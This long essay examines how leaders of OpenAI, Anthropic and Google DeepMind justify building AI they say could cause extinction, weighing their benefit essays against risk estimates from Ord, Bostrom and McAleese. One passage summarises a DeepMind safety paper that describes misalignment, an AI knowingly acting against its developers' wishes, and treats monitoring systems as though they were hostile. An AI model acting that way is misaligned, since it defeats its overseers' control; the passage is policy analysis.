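This argument is much less convincing about the near future, and OpenAI itself had given the reasons to doubt it. In the note to his February sentence about not stopping AGI "forever", Altman wrote that it was lucky that AGI would need enormous amounts of computing power, because the world would then know who was working on it. In the May post, the founders suggested that an agency could track computing and energy use. If inspectors can find every large project and hold it to an agreed rate of progress, they can also hold it to a very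 low rate. OpenAI's own proposal needs most of the surveillance that the company cited as a reason not to stop.

### Twenty-two words

Eight days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The signatories from OpenAI included Altman, Sutskever, the technology chief Mira Murati, and two more co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Hassabis and Legg signed for Google DeepMind, and both Amodeis for Anthropic. Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now ran another AI company, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leaders from Meta signed.

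The statement on extinction, which Legg and Hassabis both signed, marked a clear change of tone for DeepMind. In 2011 Legg had called AI his greatest worry for the century, but on an internet forum. When Hassabis addressed a large audience at Oxford in 2016, he talked about misuse and responsibility and did not mention extinction. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such concerns only in private.

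The signatories committed to very little. Hendrycks said he had avoided a menu of "30 potential interventions" because it would have diluted the message. This allowed people who disagreed about remedies to sign, including people building the systems in question. In March, the Future of Life Institute had organised a different letter to ask laboratories to pause work on the largest models for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk, but few came from the leading laboratories. The heads of the three companies were willing to say that their work might contribute to human extinction, but they did not adopt the six-month pause.

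### If the danger is real, why build it?

Ever since, critics have asked all three companies how their leaders can justify building a technology that they believe could kill everyone. These critics accept that the leaders sincerely believe in the danger.

OpenAI argued that the benefits would be astonishing and that nobody could stop superintelligence anyway. Anthropic argued that only people with frontier models could learn to make them safe. Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's argument. In a passage that the online commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, the company called its position "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI was coming regardless, it was better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The passage refers readers to *Core views*, where inevitability is only a background assumption. In 2023 Anthropic had written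 that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

Both replies answer a demand to stop for good better than a demand to slow down, and the best-known request in early 2023 was for a six-month pause. OpenAI did not explain in its May post why a pause of that length would need global surveillance. Altman had written in February that "slowing down may be important" at critical moments, so OpenAI disagreed with the people who wanted a pause about whether such a moment had come. It did not argue in either post that the moment had not come.

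Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario raises a further problem for the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. The company planned to warn the world so that institutions could prevent dangerous AI. If they could do that, advanced AI is not inevitable, and if they couldn't, the plan would fail in the scenario where it mattered most. Governments might be able to act together only after a frightening demonstration. Anthropic's evidence would then be valuable, but the company would be counting on somebody building a system dangerous enough to frighten governments.

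OpenAI and Anthropic gave almost no support for the premise that people need AI to get the benefits, or to get them soon enough. OpenAI wrote that the world had many problems and would need "much more help" to solve them. Anthropic compared AI's likely impact to the industrial and scientific revolutions and mentioned AlphaFold, a specialised tool. Neither company tried to show what people would lose if AGI came ten years later. Amodei made a much more detailed case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

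The two companies also did not say how much danger would be too much. Altman described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside", which gives no way to decide whether to build, because a boundless gain or loss is still boundless when multiplied by any probability above zero. Choosing between building and waiting would require estimates of how likely each outcome was and how much that likelihood would change if the company stayed out. Neither company gave either estimate in these texts.

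Anthropic addressed the question of who has the right to decide about AI through the Trust, while OpenAI offered a statement of principle. Altman wrote that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity" and called for public consultation on major decisions. In May OpenAI said, without yet knowing how it would work, that people around the world should decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems". These are rules about what an AI system may do once it exists. OpenAI did not propose asking the public whether to build superintelligence. In the week of the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future.

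## 2024 and 2025: company leaders describe the benefits in detail

In the autumn of 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay on his own website about how good life with advanced AI could be. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* came out on 23 September and is about 1,100 words long. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and is more than ten times as long. Amodei gave numbers and explained how he arrived at them, so readers can roughly estimate what people would lose by waiting longer for AGI.

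### Why Amodei had avoided the subject

Amodei gave four reasons for having said so little about the benefits. He thought he could do more good by concentrating on the risks. He worried that companies talking about the wonders of AI "can come off like propagandists". He was put off by leaders who spoke of the future like prophets taking their people to salvation. And he thought talk of uploaded minds and space exploration gave much of the discussion a science-fiction flavour, which made people take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they needed something to fight for.

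His explanation of the first reason weakens the case for Anthropic, though he did not say so. He wrote that market forces made AI and many of its benefits look inevitable, unless the risks "derail everything", but that people's actions could greatly change the risks. If that is right, somebody will deliver the cures whether or not Anthropic exists, so the cures don't justify Anthropic building AI. It can claim only that it makes a catastrophe less likely, as it did in *Core views on AI safety*. The essay is about whether advanced AI is worth having, not who should build it.

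### A country of geniuses

Amodei found the term AGI imprecise and full of hype, so he wrote about "powerful AI" instead. By this he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It would be able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and would work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and the copies could work separately or together. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

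The definition is much stricter than the one in OpenAI's Charter. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set aside the question of timing and made forecasts for the five to ten years after it arrives.

He then asked how much such a system could do. He rejected the idea that it would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little because other things hold progress back. Economists say that an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wanted people to ask in the same way how much a task gains from extra intelligence, and he listed five things that could limit the gain:

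- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and a vastly better computer would gain only a little.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can stop a technology that works, as has happened with nuclear power.
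- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expected that intelligence would eventually make it possible to get around many of these limits, for example through new kinds of experiments that don't need live animals. Hassabis had not explained in his Oxford lecture how enough thinking could replace experiments and political agreement. Amodei argued that it could do so partly, slowly and more in some fields than in others.

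### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, centres the essay on biology. He thought sceptics mistakenly imagined AI as a tool for analysing data, which is useless when the data are bad. He asked them to imagine a virtual biologist who designs experiments, has robots or people run them, and invents new methods. He saw AlphaFold as a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". This is the first real argument from any of the three companies that people need *general* AI for the medical benefits, not just more specialised tools.

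His estimate starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guessed that there is about one a year and that together they account for more than half of all progress. They are mainly new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He argued that these discoveries would come much faster if there were more brilliant scientists. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many also began as small projects that nobody thought promising.

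From this he guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, achieving "the next 50-100 years of biological progress" in five to ten years. His reason was that many discoveries are independent and researchers can pursue them at once. He called the result the "compressed 21st century". He did not expect a hundredfold speed-up because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and some experiments can't be hurried. He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year.

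The evidence is suggestive, but it comes only from successes. Nobody keeps a list of the brilliant people whose small, unfashionable projects failed, so it is hard to tell how much talent contributed. Amodei's calculation also relies on his claim that the rest of medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. Suppose those discoveries account for half of all progress and AI makes only that half ten times faster. If the other half continues alongside it at the old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times faster, and five to ten years bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. If the two kinds of work must be done in sequence, and each used to take half the time, overall progress is only about 1.8 times faster, and the same period brings 9 to 18 years' worth. He would reply that his virtual biologists speed up the ordinary work too. That is plausible for designing and interpreting experiments, but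 much less so for the wait while mice age.

Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small effect. Regulators approve a drug much faster when it clearly works, as they did with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months. The argument is good, but the vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments paid for doses in advance. A drug that slows ageing would have neither advantage. Amodei recognised that problem and hoped for reliable biological signs of ageing that researchers could measure within a few years.

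He also listed the benefits people could expect: the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most genetic disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's, the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He said he had not used a rigorous method to draw up the list. He noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year, and thought reductions of 95% or more were possible. At 2% a year, the rate falls by about 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, so his forecast depends on AI producing more than a century's worth of progress at the existing rate.

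The evidence for doubling the lifespan is weaker still. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei treated another doubling as "on trend". He admitted that most of the earlier gain came from saving children from disease, and that slowing old age is a different biological problem. He added in a note that even if scientists achieved the doubling, they might not know within the decade.

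### Where the forecasts depend on institutions

Amodei covered physical health, mental health, poverty, government, and work. His confidence fell more or less steadily from the first to the last, as more depended on how people and institutions used the discoveries.

Even in medicine, he expected regulators to matter. He counted on them to approve drugs faster when the effects were large. He also thought medicine had an unusually good record of getting finished treatments to patients, but this is true mainly in rich countries.

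Amodei once built probes for studying small groups of neurons, and he thought brain science would speed up as much as the rest of biology. He forecast cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and better concentration and mood for everyone else. AI might help by finding new drugs, measuring neurons in finer detail, explaining how networks of neurons malfunction, and coaching people. But many people with depression go untreated today because they can't afford care, have no doctor nearby or are ashamed to ask for help, so a better drug would help only some of them. He also expected parents to prevent much mental illness by screening embryos, and acknowledged that this would be controversial. Legislatures would have to decide whether to allow it.

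His third subject was poverty, about which he said he was less sure. Income per person was about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and corruption and weak government help to maintain the gap. He hoped that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" was for poor countries' economies to grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from governments making better economic decisions with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies had grown by about 10% a year for long periods. He wrote that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's level in five to ten years. Before allowing for population growth, it would raise income per person from $2,000 to only about $5,000 in five years, but to about $12,400, close to China's level,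 in ten. Half of the growth also depends on governments following AI's advice, and corrupt officials may prefer existing policies.

On peace and government, he wrote that he saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy as he expected it to favour health, since it would also give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. He thought people would have to fight for good outcomes. He described a few hopeful uses, such as helping citizens claim every public service they are entitled to or helping judges be more impartial. Governments would have to choose to introduce these uses, and those that treat their citizens worst are the least likely to do so.

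He had the least to offer on work. He thought people would find meaning in relationships and in doing difficult things for their own sake, as he did when playing video games. In the short run, people would keep jobs in whatever AI did badly or expensively. In the long run, he thought AI would become so good and so cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". The benefit in this area therefore depends on an economic system that does not yet exist. He said a universal basic income was perhaps a small part of it and that nobody had envisaged the rest.

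### Altman's shorter essays

Altman wrote as though most of this would happen on its own. In *The Intelligence Age* he predicted that everyone would have a personal team of AI experts, that children would have tutors in any subject, and that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". He attributed this to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which "got predictably better with scale". He also wrote that superintelligence might arrive in a few thousand days (three thousand days is a little over eight years), a prediction that Morris (2024) put in the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. In 2026, OpenAI's Strategic Futures team launched a blog with the same name as Altman's essay, Intelligence Age, which Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, described as a place for its writers' own views and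 not the company's.

He published *Three Observations* in February 2025. The observations concern the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
3. The social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows "super-exponentially", meaning faster than any constant rate of growth.

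He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The logarithm means that each equal step in intelligence costs, say, ten times as much as the one before, which would discourage investors unless each step is also worth more than ten times as much. The third observation is that value does rise this fast, so his conclusion depends on it. Altman supported the second observation with the price of OpenAI's own models but gave no figures for the third.

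In June 2025 Altman announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He wrote that AI was already helping people do AI research faster, and called this a "larval version" of AI improving itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the claim set off a heated debate on social media, and suggested that new research might support him. Altman expected people to get used to wonders as quickly as they had got used to ChatGPT. He was also more open about the dangers than in 2024, writing that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that a small flaw in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great harm. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

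The order is sensible, but Altman did not explain what OpenAI would do if superintelligence, which he said was close, came before a solution. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical commentary, thanked him for publishing the essay and praised much of it, but objected that he was trying to persuade people that all would be well when the default was "for everything to be not fine".

| Essay | Length | Evidence offered | Dangers admitted | Role of computing power |
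|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | 1,100 words | Deep learning has improved predictably with scale | Changes in jobs, wars over scarce AI, other "downsides" | If there is too little, AI becomes mostly a tool for the rich |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | about 14,000 words | Past discoveries in biology, past economic growth, campaigns against disease | Dictatorship, inequality, people with no economic role | It sets how many copies can run, and democracies should control the chips |
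| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | 1,300 words | Scaling laws and falling prices | Mass surveillance, power passing from workers to owners | Spending more buys more intelligence |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | 1,700 words | Numbers of users, reports from scientists | Misaligned AI, concentrated power, lost jobs | Automated construction brings the cost of intelligence close to that of electricity |

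Altman never mentions extinction in his three essays, although in 2015 he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and in 2023 he had signed the extinction statement. Losey (2024), who admired *The Intelligence Age*, conceded that its brief treatment of the dangers might make it sound like a sales pitch.

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post of September 2025, Altman argued that AI's benefits depend on building more computing power. With 10 gigawatts of it, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might be able to work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth (Altman, 2025). If there was not enough for both, people would have to choose. "No one wants to make that choice," he wrote, "so let's go build." He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He promised to explain later how OpenAI would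 pay for it, and called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

Altman applied the resource argument to curing cancer, but his case is weaker than Amodei's case for the same hope. His claim about cancer begins with "maybe", and he gave no reasoning for the figure of 10 gigawatts. By Amodei's account, a cure also has to wait for experiments and trials, which extra computers could speed up only to a certain point. Altman also did not consider that a company with limited computing power might give up something other than cancer research, such as Sora, the app for making and sharing short videos that OpenAI launched a week after his post.

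In a note in May 2024, Altman described a change in who would create the benefits. OpenAI had at first expected to build AI and use it "to create all sorts of benefits for the world", but it now expected other people to use its AI to create things "that we all benefit from". This made offering ChatGPT for free, and charging for better versions, part of the mission. It also made the benefit harder to measure, because OpenAI could count every user as a beneficiary.

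### Google DeepMind after the merger

Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. The new laboratory's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Before the merger, DeepMind had described its aim as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity, and before that as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. The wording changed from an extraordinary claim about what AI could do to a general statement of good intentions, much like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the latest version added the word "responsibly". After the merger, Hassabis also had to supply Google with products, which DeepMind had largely avoided doing.

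Hassabis kept his larger claims for interviews. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might one day help cure all disease, and when asked about the end of disease, he said it was within reach, perhaps within a decade or so. He also used the phrase "radical abundance" for a world where AI had ended scarcity. His evidence was AlphaFold and the hope of cutting drug design time from years to months or weeks. Designing a molecule is only the first step, and AlphaFold had not shown that trials could go any faster. Hassabis gave no argument for his timeline, which was much the same as the one Amodei had tried to justify. When a *Guardian* interviewer raised the fair distribution of this wealth that August, Hassabis called it more of a political question.

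In the same month as the *60 Minutes* interview, Rohin Shah, Shane Legg and 28 colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages. They thought it plausible that developers would build very capable AGI by 2030, and they included harm on the scale of human extinction among the risks. They sorted the risks into four groups:

- **Misuse:** a person uses AI to do harm.
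- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does what its developers did not want.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from how many people, companies and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

Most of the paper is about preventing misuse and misalignment, for example by restricting access to dangerous abilities, using AI to help people check other AI, and monitoring systems as though they might be hostile.

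Legg had said in 2011 that nobody could yet design safety measures for AGI because nobody knew what it would look like. In 2025 he co-authored "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", which proposed many such measures. The paper largely left structural risks, such as a race between companies, to others, so it did not address whether Google should be building AGI as fast as it was. Under its approach, society, not Google DeepMind, should judge which harms count as severe, but the paper did not describe how society would communicate that judgment to the company.

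### Democracies first

In their founding statements, the companies described AI as benefiting humanity as a whole. By 2024 their leaders were arguing that some countries should have the technology before others.

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to gain and keep power. He said there was no third option. He called for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exporting chips, and new international institutions. He repeated the contrast in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that the other likely path was governments using AI to control people "through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". But in *The Gentle Singularity* he said that superintelligence should not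 be too concentrated in any person, company or country, presumably including the United States.

Amodei developed the idea into a strategy he called an "entente", a term from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain clear military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Its worst enemies would eventually be isolated and accept the same bargain. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

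The danger he describes is real, because a dictatorship with a country of geniuses at its disposal might never fall. But the strategy is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the poor. He called it a moral imperative to get new medicines to the poorest countries within a decade, yet under the entente their governments would have to support the coalition to share in AI's benefits. Many of the poorest people live under governments they did not choose. The plan also assumes that today's democracies will stay democratic once they hold overwhelming military power, although Amodei noted recent backsliding.

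Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy within days in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that builds it first gains nothing and may lose everything. He thought specialised tools could supply most of the promised benefits without that risk. His objection holds against the entente strategy, which calls for democracies to build quickly now, before developers have solved the control problem, although Amodei could answer that his essay is about a future in which they have solved it. Tegmark's alternative has the weakness Amodei identified, that specialised tools help most where scientists already know what question to ask.

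On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had published the list in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In the post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

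The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders will find this harder to check than whether Google was building weapons, because how much human oversight a weapon needs is a matter of opinion, and Google will usually be the one to decide. A company can reasonably believe, as many people do, that democracies need good weapons. But Google had accepted the limit on weapons in the name of humanity, and Hassabis, whose company had once promised to rule out certain uses of AI altogether, helped to explain its removal.

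### Barkett's study of the two 2024 essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* as pieces of persuasion. The study borrows an idea from the sociology of science, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which is a shared picture of a desirable future that technology will bring and that powerful institutions present in public. Barkett, of Columbia University, used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that looks at how a text's wording, framing and omissions support its author's position. Barkett examined each essay separately, then looked for features that survived the differences in length and style, and found four:

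- **Self-exemption:** the author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises prophets before forecasting the end of most disease.
- **Teleological naturalisation:** AI appears as the next step in history and not as something particular companies chose to build. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences and sums up years of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
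- **Qualified acknowledgement:** the author admits a risk and at once absorbs it into an optimistic account. Altman raises job losses and then says he has no fear that people will run out of things to do.
- **Implicit indispensability:** the company seems essential to the good future, though the author never presents it as a business with investors and competitors.

Barkett argued that rivals with different cultures had good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably comes in part from the position they share. If so, asking leaders to write more modestly would change little. Barkett wanted forums in which the companies have to appear as commercial actors and acknowledge that they are arguing for their own interests. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus did something similar, but only for investors.

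The fourth finding is the most convincing. Neither Altman nor Amodei discusses revenue or competitors, or asks whether someone else should be building AI. The first finding fits Amodei very well but Altman hardly at all. Barkett cites Altman's admission that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", but this is a concession about risk, and Altman does not distance himself from prophecy anywhere in the essay.

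Barkett also claims that Amodei's predictions would have been just as large without his caveats. But Amodei used his limiting factors to explain why he expected a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one, and he refused to forecast that AI would favour democracy. Barkett presents "eternal 1991" as a prediction of permanent triumph, whereas Amodei introduced it as an optimistic possibility and thought the victory of democracy "perhaps not even likely".

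The study covers only two texts, read by one person, and no second reader checked whether the four moves are easy to recognise. Barkett acknowledged having no data on audiences, so the study can't show that either essay persuaded anyone. It also made no comparison with a company in a different position, so Barkett could not rule out that any chief executive writing about a new technology would make the same moves. The study's introduction dates each essay about a month late, and Barkett says that Amodei mentions Anthropic twice, when he does so at least four times. These problems don't undermine the main comparison, but it is better treated as a careful interpretation than as a measurement.

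### What can be said for Amodei's essay

Losey, the commentator who had thought Altman's essay might sound like a sales pitch, called Amodei's "a breath of fresh air" in the title of *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*. In *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a version of the same article, he called the biology forecasts "detailed and compelling" and thought Amodei was better qualified to make them than his other forecasts. A lay reader's approval doesn't make the forecasts right, but Amodei said which discoveries he expected to speed up, by how much and why, so a biologist can tell him where he is wrong. Nobody could do that with a phrase as vague as "radical abundance". Amodei invited such correction, describing the essay as a starting point for a group of experts who would write a better one.

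It is also unfair to accuse Amodei of hiding the dangers. He said that he was describing a world in which "everything goes right" and that he would keep talking mostly about risks. He returned to those risks at length in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, described as the follow-up to the earlier essay.

But a forecast of what happens if everything goes right can't show that building powerful AI is a good bet without an estimate of how likely that is, and the essay gives none. The essay does describe what people would lose by waiting, which had been missing. By Amodei's account, human scientists would make most of these medical advances without powerful AI, but 50 to 100 years later, so the benefit he describes in medicine is mainly that cures arrive sooner. For hundreds of millions of people who are ill or old now, that would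 determine whether they live or die. People born in the next century would have the cures either way, but an extinction would mean that they were never born. How much risk is worth taking to get the cures sooner depends largely on how one weighs these two groups, which Amodei did not discuss.

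## The claim that humanity needs AI to survive other dangers

People who run AI companies sometimes suggest that humanity needs AI to survive other dangers that might kill everyone. This claim is different from the promise that AI will make life much better, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve disease and climate. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would transform millions of lives, but Alzheimer's cannot cause human extinction, whereas an engineered virus might. If AI lowers the chance of extinction from pandemics, war or climate change, a company can weigh that reduction directly against the extinction risk from AI itself.

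### Who has made the claim

The founding statements do not claim that humanity needs AI to survive other dangers. DeepMind promised in its slogan to solve "everything else" but named no danger. In its launch post and Charter, OpenAI wrote about AI's benefits and the danger of AI itself, but did not claim that AI would protect humanity from other threats. Anthropic's certificate refers to "the long term benefit of humanity", which could include survival but doesn't mention it. OpenAI came closest to the claim in 2019, when it referred to "planetary-scale problems".

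Hassabis has come closer to this claim in interviews. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, from April 2025, he said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, citing climate change and disease. He did not expect countries to act together quickly enough on the climate, so he thought only more technology would solve it, including new energy sources that AI would help develop. This adds a warning about a future without AI to his old idea of AI as a "meta-solution" to any problem, but he spoke of worry about society, not extinction. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) quoted him predicting a "new golden era of discovery" with personalised medicine, fusion power and travel to the stars, which is only a promise of a better life. Google DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* also presents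 him as an optimist about the world's "major challenges".

In their 2024 essays, Altman and Amodei promised that AI would make life better, but neither argued that humanity would be more likely to die out without it. Altman listed fixing the climate alongside founding a space colony among the triumphs that AI would eventually make commonplace. Amodei's forecast about infectious disease covered only natural diseases, not engineered ones.

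No company has put the claim that humanity needs AI to survive other dangers into a text that outsiders could hold it to. The claim is still worth testing, because if it were true, it would be the best reason any of them could give for risking everyone's lives.

### What waiting ten years would cost

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The figures below come from his interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, and from a commentary, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

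| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as permanent tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
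| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's estimates for the risks other than AI add up to about 9%. He put the risk from all sources at 1 in 6, or about 17%, and the risk from AI at 10%, which leaves about 7% for everything else. He rounded his figures, and using 9% favours people who want to build AI soon.

Ord's estimates for climate change and natural pandemics, the risks closest to those Hassabis named, add up to 0.11% for the century. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained that he had become less worried about climate change because emissions were well below the worst path scientists had considered, and very high warming from a given amount of carbon looked less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had gone up after Russia invaded Ukraine. On Ord's numbers, AI that ended climate change and every natural disease would do an enormous amount of good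 but barely change humanity's chance of survival.

Hassabis's reason for needing AI, that countries will not act together in time on the climate, also counts against building it quickly. Two months before he gave TIME that reason, he told Axios (2025) that racing makes it harder to keep AI safe, that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that such agreement seems very difficult, giving climate change as an example. If he is right about cooperation, the world is badly placed to control AI, which Ord thought a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

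Suppose the 9% is spread evenly over the century, at about 0.9 percentage points per decade. Suppose also that AI, if it went well, would end all the other dangers on the day it arrived. Waiting ten years to build it would then add about 0.9 points of risk from those dangers. If ten more years of safety research cut the risk from AI by more than that, say from 10% to 9%, waiting would make humanity more likely to survive.

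The assumption that AI would end every other danger at once is very generous. The "other" category includes permanent tyranny, which Altman and Amodei have both warned that AI could make easier. Ord also pointed out that language models make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to make and spread a new pathogen. The comparison changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | How much a ten-year delay must cut AI risk to be worthwhile |
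|---|---|
| AI ends all other existential risk at once | 0.9 points |
| AI ends half of it | 0.45 points |
| AI ends half of the rest but doubles the risk of engineered pandemics | Nothing: waiting is better even if AI gets no safer |
| Weaker AI doubles the pandemic risk during the wait, and stronger AI would end it | 1.2 points |
| AI ends all other existential risk and gives ten more years of life to everyone who would have died of ordinary causes during the wait | About 2.8 points |
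| The same, but each ordinary death counts as much as a death in an extinction | About 8.5 points |

The last two rows use a figure from Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which over ten years is about 620 million people, or 7.6% of everyone alive. If AI could have saved them all and given them lives as long as anyone else's, a ten-year delay would have to remove most of Ord's 10% risk to be worth it. If AI gave them only ten more years each, each would gain much less than the average person would lose in an extinction, which Bostrom assumes is about 40 years of life.

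Most of the estimate for risks other than AI is also guesswork. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and the commentary called even that too confident. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which specialists gave engineered pathogens about a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, less than a third of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same source. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave about 0.9% for all other causes of extinction combined, including AI. If the superforecasters are right, both delaying AI and building it are less dangerous than Ord's figures suggest.

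The comparison depends mostly on how much ten years of delay would reduce the risk from AI, which nobody knows. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Ten years would then lower it by ten points, enough to justify the delay in every row of the table. McAleese called these estimates very uncertain, but in the basic case a delay is worthwhile if research lowers the risk by even a tenth of a point each year.

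McAleese also explains the main weakness of spreading the risk evenly. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A *step risk* comes all at once, when somebody first builds a dangerous technology. AI is a step risk, but so are some of the other dangers. If a cheap way to make a deadly virus is eight years away, a ten-year delay would leave people to face it without superintelligence, and would add far more than 0.9 points of risk. If it is forty years away, the same delay would add much less.

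### The case for building soon

Bostrom makes the best case against waiting, though he relies mainly on ordinary death rather than extinction. He compares building AI to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die of the disease without it. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics often make, that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity.

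His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

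(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the operation succeeds but adds only 20 years, the right-hand side stays the same, 1,400 becomes 60, and the limit falls to 33%.

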